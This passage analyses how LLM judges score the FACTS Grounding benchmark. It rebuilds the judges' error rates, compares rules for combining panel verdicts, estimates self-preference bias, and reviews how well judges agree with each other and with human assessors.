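Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly modified the prompt. They do not publish false-accept rates, but the rates can be rebuilt from precision and recall. The new validation set has 320 answers, and the published figures fit 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a recall of 83.33%, so it passed 210 of the 252 grounded answers and failed 42. Its precision is 85.71%, which means that those 210 are 85.71% of everything it passed. It must then have passed 245 answers in total, of which 35 were ungrounded. The same steps give the counts for the other judges:

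| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded answers passed (of 68) | Grounded answers failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chosen) | New | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 (chosen) | New | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) |
| GPT-5 | Old | 49 (72%) | 18 (7%) |
| GPT-4o | Old | 48 (71%) | 29 (12%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 49 (72%) | 54 (21%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) |

One of the two current judges passes about half of the ungrounded answers, and the other passes about a third. Both are again less accurate than a judge that passes every answer would be. Such a judge would score 79%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 76% and GPT-5 scores 72%.

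These rates are imprecise because they rest on only 68 ungrounded answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from about 22% to 44% for GPT-5. Even at the low end of these ranges, both judges pass more than a fifth of ungrounded answers. The false-reject rates are more precise, to within about five points either way, because they rest on 252 grounded answers.

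The old judges did much worse on this validation set than on the first one. GPT-4o's false-accept rate rose from 32% to 71%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 56% to 85%. Part of the difference may come from the template. Cheng and colleagues refer to a single old prompt, but the first leaderboard used two, and Gemini's results here closely resemble its earlier ones with the sentence list (87% and 1%). The template can't explain Claude's result, because its rate was 72% here but only 45% and 34% with the two templates in the first test. The ungrounded answers in the second set were probably harder to catch, perhaps because newer models had written some of them. A judge's error rate on one set of answers may therefore not hold on another.

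With the old prompt, GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at catching ungrounded answers. It passed 49 and GPT-4o passed 48, although GPT-5 wrongly failed fewer grounded answers. With the new prompt, GPT-5 passed 27 fewer ungrounded answers but wrongly failed 51 more grounded ones. The effect varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not chosen, became more lenient under the new prompt and passed 61 ungrounded answers instead of 45.

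Stricter prompts have had a similar drawback elsewhere. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a legal citation does not support the statement it is attached to. Extra instructions to check the cited page helped the models catch more bad citations, but the share of good citations they rejected also rose, by between 1 and 25 percentage points.

### Are newer judges better?

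People outside Google cannot run a 2026 model on the private FACTS Grounding answers, so the evidence about newer judges comes from other datasets. Liu and colleagues used whole answers from RAGTruth, 943 ungrounded and 1,732 grounded. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a decision model, on 495 single claims from LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson ran an unnamed frontier model by itself on a sample of 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and their rates are averages over the collection's 11 datasets.

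| Judge | Material | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Whole answers | 5.9% | 28.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Jev (decision model) | Whole answers | 20.6% | 14.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Perplexity's decision model | Whole answers | 31.5% | 3.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | Single claims | 14.1% | 26.6% | Do Rosario and Atef |
| Jev (decision model) | Single claims | 23.2% | 18.2% | Do Rosario and Atef |
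| Unnamed frontier model | Single claims | 20.5% | 20.3% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | Legal citations, first dataset | 40.2% | 13.1% | *Is this Citation on Point?* |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | Legal citations, second dataset | 18.0% | 14.4% | *Is this Citation on Point?* |

(The false-reject rates from Do Rosario and Atef are rebuilt from the share of claims that each judge called supported.)

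The general-purpose models passed a smaller share of ungrounded items than GPT-5 did for FACTS Grounding, except on the first set of legal citations. GPT-6 Sol's rate of 5.9% is the most impressive, and it was measured on whole answers. But the model also failed 29% of the grounded answers, about the same share as GPT-5. Its balanced accuracy was 83%, nearly the same as the two decision models in the same test, although they made very different errors. Balanced accuracy alone does not show whether a judge passes a third of the ungrounded answers or fails more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

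The datasets may also have made the newer judges look better than they are. RAGTruth dates from 2024, and the older models that wrote its answers may have made more obvious errors than current models do. The labels for both RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact have been public since then, so the judges may have seen them in training. Where a judge was given single claims, it also didn't have to find the one bad sentence in a long answer.

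Model judges sometimes miss even fairly plain errors. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, took questions and passages from GaRAGe, changed one fact wherever it appeared in the passages, and had models answer from the altered text. In one case, they changed a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games to 35%. The judges, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then checked the answers against the original passages. In 1,212 verdicts on answers that had simply adopted the false fact, they missed it 187 times, or 15%. These errors were easier to spot than additions the source doesn't mention, because the original passages directly contradicted them.

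More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Do Rosario and Atef raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort, and its false-accept rate fell only from 14.1% to 13.1%, a difference of two claims. Their prompt told the model not to write out its reasoning, so one that encouraged it might have helped more. High reasoning effort did help GPT-5.4 on the legal citations, but it still missed 40% of the bad ones in the first dataset.

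Studies that compare judges without human labels for every claim can show only that one judge is stricter than another. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a system that answers questions about data centers from a collection of documents. Their main judge found support for 126 of the 128 claims in the system's answers, while a stricter judge found support for about 116.

Layout can also affect verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on essays, harmful content and AI agents' actions. On most of the benchmarks, the judges had their lowest average scores when only a text's spacing or indentation was changed. These were not grounding tests, and most used just ten examples each. Still, a validation set with only one layout per answer would not reveal such a weakness.

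Newer judges probably miss fewer ungrounded answers than the judges in FACTS Grounding, but nobody has shown this on the same answers. The best-performing general-purpose models still wrongly fail between a fifth and almost a third of grounded material, so much of the apparent progress may come from stricter grading rather than a better ability to tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones.

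## How are several judges' verdicts combined into one score?

Judges of similar accuracy can differ a lot in strictness, so a single judge's score depends heavily on which model it is. FACTS Grounding has always used more than one judge, mainly because Google suspected that a model would favor its own answers. A panel needs a rule for combining verdicts into one score, and that rule can matter as much as the choice of judges.

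### Four rules applied to the same verdicts

The simplest rule is *averaging*, which takes the mean of the percentages of answers that each judge passed. In a *majority vote*, an answer passes if more than half the judges pass it. *Unanimity* can be required for either verdict, but here it means that an answer fails only if every judge rejects it. The first version of FACTS Grounding used this rule in a separate check for answers that did not address the request. Under a *minority veto*, an answer fails if a set number of judges, fewer than half, reject it. On a panel of three that number can only be one, so all three judges have to pass an answer, but the number can be higher on larger panels.

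Suppose a model writes ten answers. Human labelers mark seven of them as grounded, and judges A, B and C grade all ten as follows.

| Answer | Human label | A | B | C | Majority | Unanimity | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Grounded | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5 and 6 | Grounded | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 7 | Grounded | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
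| 8 | Ungrounded | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 9 | Ungrounded | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | Ungrounded | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Share passed** | **70%** | **90%** | **70%** | **50%** | **80%** | **90%** | **40%** |

Averaging has no column because it gives no verdict on single answers. It gives only an overall score of 70%, the mean of 90%, 70% and 50%. The same 30 verdicts produce a score of 40%, 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the rule.

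In this example, the average equals the true share of grounded answers, while the majority vote is ten points too high. But the majority vote is wrong about only one answer, number 8, so it would work well for filtering out bad answers, where an average would be of no use.

Averaging gives an answer partial credit when the judges disagree. Answer 9 passed with one of the three judges, so it adds a third of an answer to the total. An average score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the panel found 70% of the answers fully grounded.

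The rule can also change which model wins. Suppose a second model's answers are more clear-cut, so all three judges pass six and reject the other four. It scores 60% under every rule. It loses to the first model under averaging, majority vote and unanimity, but beats it by 20 points under the veto.

### The panel's bias is the average of its members' biases

FACTS Grounding averages. For a panel like this, what matters is each judge's net bias, the difference between the share of answers it passes and the share that are really grounded. If *g* is the grounded share, then

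bias = (1 − *g*) × false-accept rate − *g* × false-reject rate

False accepts raise a judge's score and false rejects lower it. Judge A above wrongly passed two answers, for a bias of +20 points. Judge C wrongly failed two, for a bias of −20. Judge B made one mistake of each kind, so it had no bias even though it was wrong as often as the others. The three biases average to zero, so the average score was correct. If another judge with A's verdicts replaced C, the average would rise to 83%, and adding more judges like A would make it even less accurate.

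The error rates on Google's validation sets show how far the biases of the real panels cancel.

| Panel and validation set | Judge | Answers passed | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: 406 answers, 344 grounded | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 361 | +4.2 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 333 | −2.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 305 | −9.6 |
| | *Panel average* | *333* | *−2.7* |
| Second version: 320 answers, 252 grounded | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 245 | −2.2 |
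| | GPT-5 | 205 | −14.7 |
| | *Panel average* | *225* | *−8.4* |

In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro's leniency partly offset GPT-4o's strictness. The two current judges both passed too few answers, so their errors did not offset each other, and the panel was further off than Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been alone. These biases apply only to these sets of answers. If a larger share of the answers were ungrounded, false accepts would count for more and the same judges would look more lenient.

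### The first version's results

Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's verdicts on nine models, separately for the public and private halves of the benchmark. On the public half, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers scored 90.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro itself as the judge, 83.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76.0% with GPT-4o. Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, so chance can't explain a 14-point gap between judges of the same answers.

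These three percentages, which average 83.3%, also don't determine what score a different rule would have given, because that depends on which answers each judge rejected. If the judges rejected mostly the same answers, a veto would have given 76%, and if they rejected entirely different ones, it would have given just under 50%. A majority vote could have given anything from 75% to 100%.

The five highest-scoring models are listed below, with each score averaged across the two halves. These scores were calculated before answers that did not address the request were removed.

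| Model that wrote the answers | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.1 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 90.1 | 79.4 | 87.4 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 79.8 |

Removing the off-topic answers lowered every score slightly and swapped the top two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental finished first with 83.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash with 82.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 80.0%.

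Jacovi and colleagues also merged the six rankings of the models, one from each of the three judges on each of the two halves, using the Condorcet method from voting theory. This method compares the models in pairs, and one model beats another if it is ahead in more of the rankings. The size of the lead doesn't count, so a judge that spreads its scores widely has no more influence than one that bunches them together. The merged ranking was identical to the one based on averages.

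This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both methods use the same six sets of scores and a bias shared by all the judges would affect both. The pairwise comparisons also don't determine first place. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental was ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash in three of the six final rankings and behind it in the other three. The bottom two models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were tied in the same way. Something other than a majority of the rankings must have decided those places. The top two averages also differ by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.8 points on each.

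### Do judges favor their own answers?

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the benchmark, it said that it combined judges from different developers because a judge might give higher scores to answers from its own model family, a tendency called *self-preference*. Jacovi and colleagues report that the judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, and that this fits with earlier research. They don't show the calculation.

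A judge that scores its own answers higher may be biased, or its answers may be better. Comparing its scores with the other judges' helps to distinguish the two. In the table above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 85.0% of its own answers, 4.0 points more than its average for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Those two judges scored Claude's answers 0.6 points lower, on average, than the other two models' answers. Claude therefore favored its own answers by 4.6 points more than the other judges did. The same calculation gives 3.8 points for GPT-4o, which scored its own answers about the same as the other two models' answers, while the other judges scored them well below.

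The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is only 0.6 points. It scored itself 2.1 points above the other two models, but those models also scored it higher, so most of its lead probably reflects quality. The mean for the three judges is 3.0 points, close to the published figure. This is a rough estimate, because it rests on three models and the scores have margins of error of two to three points, but it suggests that better answers do not fully explain why judges score themselves higher.

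What remains could arise because a judge favors its own style or because it repeats its own mistakes. If a model misread the clinic's document and wrote that the clinic treated 1,200 adults, it could misread the document the same way when grading the answer, and might equally pass a rival's answer with the same error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that tests of self-preference need to rule this out. It defines the bias as the extra probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. The proposed test uses questions that the judge got wrong and compares its preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a wrong answer from a stand-in model of similar ability. If the average difference is not above zero, the test provides evidence that the judge struggles with hard questions, but not that it prefers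 its own answers.

FACTS Grounding's published error rates cannot replace that test, because they cover all the answers together and the test requires separating answers by which model wrote them. The result would mainly matter to someone trying to build a better judge. It matters less for the leaderboard, because a judge that overlooks the kinds of errors it tends to make inflates its developer's score just as much as one that favors its own style.

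*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against self-preference. In the study, judges scored selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not affect the results. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. However, judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

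The judges' prompts in FACTS Grounding contain the request, the document and the answer, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. The labeling effect should therefore be rare, unless an answer names its model. But the finding that blind judges are fair may not apply to FACTS, because an answer of several paragraphs, unlike a selection, has a style that judges might recognize. This could explain why FACTS found a self-preference of a few points and Chae and colleagues did not.

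### What averaging does to self-preference

Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's bias but doesn't eliminate it. If one judge on a panel of three adds 3.23 points to the scores of its own developer's models, those models' average score rises by 3.23 ÷ 3, or 1.1 points. On a panel of two, it rises by 1.6 points.

The remaining bias can distort the ranking when only some developers have a judge on the panel, because those without one fall behind by 1.1 or 1.6 points. If every developer had one judge with the same bias, all the scores would be slightly too high but the order would be right. Unequal biases can also distort the ranking among developers on the panel. By the estimates above, bias added 1.5 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average in the first version, 1.3 to GPT-4o's and only 0.2 to Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

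With a majority vote among three judges, one judge's favoritism can change a result only when the other two disagree with each other.

Ignoring each judge's verdicts on its own developer's models would do more harm than good, because the judges differ so much in strictness. GPT-4o, the strictest judge, would no longer grade its own answers, so its average would rise from 79.8% to 82.8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro would lose its most lenient judge, and its average would fall from 82.7% to 79.1%. GPT-4o would move from last to first among the three judge models without any change in the answers. Ignoring these verdicts would work only if the benchmark first adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness.

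Dropping the same judge from every model's score avoids this problem and provides a check for bias. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge, the two Gemini Flash models still average about 83% before disqualification, four points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a biased Gemini judge cannot explain Google's lead in the first version.

### The second version and its judges

Cheng and colleagues still averaged the judges' verdicts in the second version, released in December 2025. It uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so there is no majority when they disagree. Averaging counts a split verdict as half a pass.

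Anthropic no longer has a judge on the panel. The only model of its that appears in the published comparison of candidate judges is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, tested with the old prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a newer Claude model would have been a worse judge than the two chosen. These were some of the results:

| Model | Grounding score | Developer has a judge on the panel |
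|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (±2.0) | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (±2.1) | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (±2.1) | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (±2.1) | Yes |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (±3.3) | No |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 (±2.3) | No |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (±2.3) | Yes |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 (±2.3) | No |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (±2.3) | No |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 (±2.3) | Yes |
| o3 | 36.2 (±2.2) | Yes |

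The top four models all come from the two developers with judges, and the models in second and third place are the judges themselves. But self-preference would have to be about four times the 1.6-point bonus seen in the first version to explain the gap of almost seven points between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. o3 and GPT-5.1 also scored poorly despite having a judge from the same developer. The bonus would matter more between models with close scores. The choice of judges could account for most of GPT-5 mini's 2.2-point lead over Claude 4 Sonnet. Cheng and colleagues report only the combined grounding score for each model, so the check on the first version's judges can't be repeated with these figures.

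Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across the four FACTS benchmarks but scored five points lower on grounding than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model is best at giving answers supported by a source document.

### Why the two versions' scores are not comparable

The best score was 83.6% in December 2024 and 74.2% a year later. The requests are the same, but the judges are much stricter, so the lower score in the second table doesn't show that models became worse at grounding.

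Cheng and colleagues tested both sets of judges on the same 320 answers, so their results give a rough estimate of the score each panel would have reported. The old judges, using the old prompt, passed 307, 271 and 247 answers, an average of 85.9%. The new panel's average was 70.3%, so changing the judges and prompt lowered the score by almost 16 points. According to the human labels, the true share was 78.8%, about midway between the two.

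Scores for individual models point to a drop of similar size. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a preview of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. The site doesn't name the judges, but these scores are probably from the first version. In the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, about 14 and 15 points lower, respectively. The preview may have differed somewhat from the final model.

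The size of the drop depends on how many of a model's answers are grounded, so subtracting 15 points from every old score would not make the two versions comparable. On the 320 answers, the old panel passed an average of 89% of the grounded ones and 76% of the ungrounded ones, and the new panel passed 78% and 42%. These rates imply a drop of 13 points for a model with 90% grounded answers and 22 points for a model with 50%. The weaker model drops further because the change of judges and prompt mostly affected ungrounded answers. These drops are only rough illustrations, because the rates come from one set of answers and would put every model between 76% and 89% under the old judges, while the first version's actual scores went as low as 62%. To compare models across the two versions, someone would have to run the new judges on the old models' answers.

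### The leaderboard in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Evals* page says that the second version replaces the original benchmark. Kaggle now tests the models, keeps the private examples and publishes the leaderboard, according to Google DeepMind's December announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Google owns Kaggle, a data science platform, so the benchmark is still not independent of Google, whose models it both tests and uses as judges.

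In the latest available standings, from March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first for grounding with 76.2%. That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in December 2025, a difference about as large as the margin of error on a single score. One of the judges is also closely related to GPT-5.2, so its lead is too small to mean much. There is no sign that the judges have changed since December. The newsletter gives 67.7%, held by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as the highest average over the four FACTS benchmarks, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached 68.8% in December. A change in the scoring or in the list of models could explain this.

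### When one judge may be enough

Two other FACTS benchmarks each use one judge instead of a panel. FACTS Parametric, which asks short factual questions that models must answer from memory, has Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each answer three times and averages the grades. Cheng and colleagues compared this with a mixed panel in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 each graded once. They kept the single judge because both methods ranked the models in the same order and one judge was simpler to maintain. FACTS Search uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as its judge.

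A single judge is easier to defend for these tasks than for grounding. It is given the correct answer, often only a name or a number, and decides whether the model's answer matches, which leaves little room for taste or strictness. In grounding, the judge has to check a long answer against a document that may be thousands of words long, and two reasonable judges can differ over how much inference to allow.

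Asking the same judge three times reduces random variation between its grades, but it doesn't remove any bias the judge has toward Gemini's answers. The comparison with the mixed panel is a better test for such a bias, although one of the panel's three votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores can also change without changing the order. In FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points and GPT-5 by more than 20, so a bias of a few points would leave it in first place under either method. In grounding, the second to fourth places are within one point of each other, so a bias of that size could easily change their order.

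## How far do judges agree with one another and with people?

Two judges can give a model the same average score and still disagree about which of its answers are ungrounded. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a paper on a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the assistant's answers for groundedness from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63, but their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

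### Three measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that judges A and B each fail 6 of 100 answers:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 89 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 1 |

The judges agree on 90% of the answers, yet they have only one failed answer in common.

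*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

If judges A and B each passed 94% of the answers at random, they would both pass 88.36% (0.94²) and both fail 0.36% (0.06²), so they would agree on 88.72%. They actually agree on 90%, which is barely higher, so kappa is only 0.11.

*Agreement on the negative class*, or negative agreement, ignores the answers that both judges pass. It is twice the number of answers that both fail, divided by the total number of fails from the two judges. Here it is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. If half the answers were ungrounded and each judge failed 50, including 45 that both failed, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80 and negative agreement 0.90.

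Statisticians call this drop in kappa a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it becomes noticeable once one class makes up more than 60% of the cases. Grounded answers made up about 80% or more of both FACTS Grounding validation sets. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can be negative when raw agreement is high. Both papers find that another measure, AC1, stays close to raw agreement in such cases. AC1 for A and B would be 0.89, but that is little use to someone who wants to know which answers are ungrounded. Negative agreement addresses that question directly, but it is imprecise when there are few fails.

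Even when most answers are rated highly, a low score on a chance-corrected measure can show that raters disagree about which answers deserve low ratings. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated 100 answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.78, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.01. The paper attributes the low alpha to ratings crowding near the top of the scale, not to genuine disagreement. But alpha would have been high if the three had given their few low ratings to the same answers, so their ratings are weak evidence about which answers were unfaithful.

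On other tasks too, raw agreement can make judges look better than kappa does. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on a benchmark of which chatbot answers people prefer. Raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Part of the gap is probably because the raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie. Judges' rankings also changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on this benchmark and twentieth on one that tests correctness. A judge's record on other tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will grade grounding.

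### GPT-4o and human assessors

The largest comparison of a model's support judgments with people's comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation program run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thakur and colleagues used answers on 36 topics from 45 submissions to TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o and a human assessor each read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then labeled the support as full, partial or none. The assessors labeled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs on 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and 4,165 pairs on the other 14 topics with those labels shown.

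GPT-4o chose the same label as people 56% of the time when they worked from scratch. The table shows each combination of labels as a share of all pairs, with some cells calculated from the totals for each label.

| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| **Partial** | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| **None** | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

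In most disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessor, one of them had chosen partial support. They chose opposite ends of the scale for only 7% of pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, giving the higher label for 31% of pairs and the lower one for 13%. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o considered a pair partly supported and the assessor considered it unsupported.

These figures imply a kappa of about 0.33. If only full support counted as a pass, GPT-4o and the assessors would have agreed on 74% of pairs, and GPT-4o would have passed about 27% of the pairs the assessors would have failed.

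GPT-4o did much better at ranking the submissions. Its rank correlation with the human scores (Kendall's tau) was above 0.79, so GPT-4o and the assessors put about nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order. Many individual disagreements must have cancelled out or affected all the submissions alike. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* for a different task, judging whether retrieved documents are relevant. Their model judges closely matched human rankings of whole submissions but varied more on individual topics. To grade support, the 2025 track kept the three-level scale and used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, alongside the human assessors.

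### What human labels are worth

When the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, exact matches rose to 72%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the assessors tended to accept the label unless it was obviously wrong. Seeing the label may have helped them find evidence they had missed. It may also have *anchored* them, meaning that they stayed close to the label without good reason.

The details fit either explanation. Pairs that GPT-4o called partly supported and the assessor called unsupported fell from 15% to about 8% of all pairs. But the assessors rejected GPT-4o's full-support labels outright about as often as before, for 6.3% of pairs compared with 5.9%. They apparently still corrected what they saw as clear errors but accepted GPT-4o's label in less clear cases.

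The two groups also labeled different topics, so easier material could explain some of the rise. A clean test would have people label the same pairs with and without the suggestion. Until someone does that, the 72% is not good evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy, because its own labels influenced the standard it was measured against.

Thakur and colleagues also asked another person to label, from scratch, 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. In the first group of topics, the new label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original assessor's 31% of the time. In the second group, it matched them 52% and 37% of the time. The remaining labels matched neither.

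This result suggests that many of GPT-4o's apparent errors were the assessors' errors. If the independent person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessor were both right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was right on about 78% of the pairs labeled from scratch and the assessor on about 70%. But one person's opinion cannot settle who was right, and nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. The assessors and the independent person also differed greatly in strictness. Across the disputed pairs, the assessors chose "no support" for 47%, while the independent person chose "full support" for 50%. GPT-4o was between them, choosing "partial support" for about half.

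Some of the human errors were oversights. One assessor marked a sentence as unsupported even though it made the same points as the passage, which listed Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as both 19 and described their romance as "perfectly age-appropriate". Thakur and colleagues found that assessors often missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when it had no basis in the passage, perhaps because they knew the topic. GPT-4o, by contrast, sometimes overlooked the end of the sentence it was checking, treated police and security specialists as the same thing, or chose partial support because the passage merely had a similar theme.

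Better procedures can reduce oversights. Ding and colleagues found that finding the relevant evidence was the slowest part of labeling, so their tool highlights the parts of the document that relate to each sentence. An annotator who marks a sentence as unfaithful must also give evidence and reasons, and a second annotator reviews every label. But the highlighting could create its own anchoring effect if annotators stop reading the rest of the document.

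Another problem with labels for whole answers is that labelers tend to approve summaries that are mostly correct, as Zhang and colleagues found. How often this happens seems to vary widely. The share of human-approved summaries in which all five of their model judges flagged an error ranged from 2% in one benchmark to 40% in another. Zhang and colleagues point out that the judge that agrees best with such labels is not necessarily the best at checking, because a judge that overlooks isolated errors will match labelers who do the same.

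### Judges compared with one another

Comparing model judges with each other shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge, without paying for human labels. But it can't show which judge is right, and judges may agree because they make the same mistakes.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five graders on the same cited answers to scientific questions. The share of citations graded as unsupported ranged from about 3% with AttrScore, a small model trained to check citations, to about 18% with a DeBERTa model trained on textual entailment. GPT-4o, RAGAS and a judge from the research system OpenScholar were in between.

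Three of the graders also checked a sample of 300 citations. The counts in the table are rebuilt from the published rates.

| Pair of graders | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 92% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 84% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 83% | 0.23 | 0.30 |

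Negative agreement is similarly low for all three pairs, but for different reasons. DeBERTa flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, plus 44 others, so those two differed mainly in strictness. Even if DeBERTa's 53 flags had included all 13, their negative agreement would have been only 0.39. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged more similar numbers of citations, so their negative agreement could have reached 0.79, but they had only five flagged citations in common. They differed mainly in which citations they flagged, although with so few flags the 95% confidence interval for their negative agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

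Much of the rise from 3% to 18% probably comes from graders rejecting good citations. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, AttrScore wrongly rejected 10% of supported claims, GPT-4o 54% and DeBERTa 75%. They wrongly accepted 46%, 8% and 3% of unsupported claims, respectively. But these rates can't be applied directly to the cited answers. DeBERTa flagged only about 18% of the 300 citations, and it would have flagged many more if most were sound and it rejected three-quarters of the sound ones.

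The graders were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Their AUROC, which does not depend on a grader's pass mark, was between 0.87 and 0.90 on the labeled claims. Goo and colleagues conclude that rates of unsupported citations from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same grader and procedure. They propose using human-labeled examples to set the pass mark, which allows a statistical guarantee on how many unsupported citations pass.

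Judges differed even more clearly in strictness on a Microsoft benchmark of questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 5,414 short statements that correct answers should contain. Three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked whether each model's answer contained them, and the majority verdict counted. Gemini passed 42% of the statements, GPT 54% and Claude 64%. The judges differed by 22 points even though they didn't see the files and only checked for required content, which should be easier than searching a document for support.

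Shaik and colleagues defend the panel with two arguments. First, pairs of judges agreed on 78% to 89% of statements, with kappas of 0.58 to 0.77, and regrading the same answers barely changed a model's score. Second, no two judges could replace all three, because each pair disagreed on at least 11% of statements and needed the third to decide.

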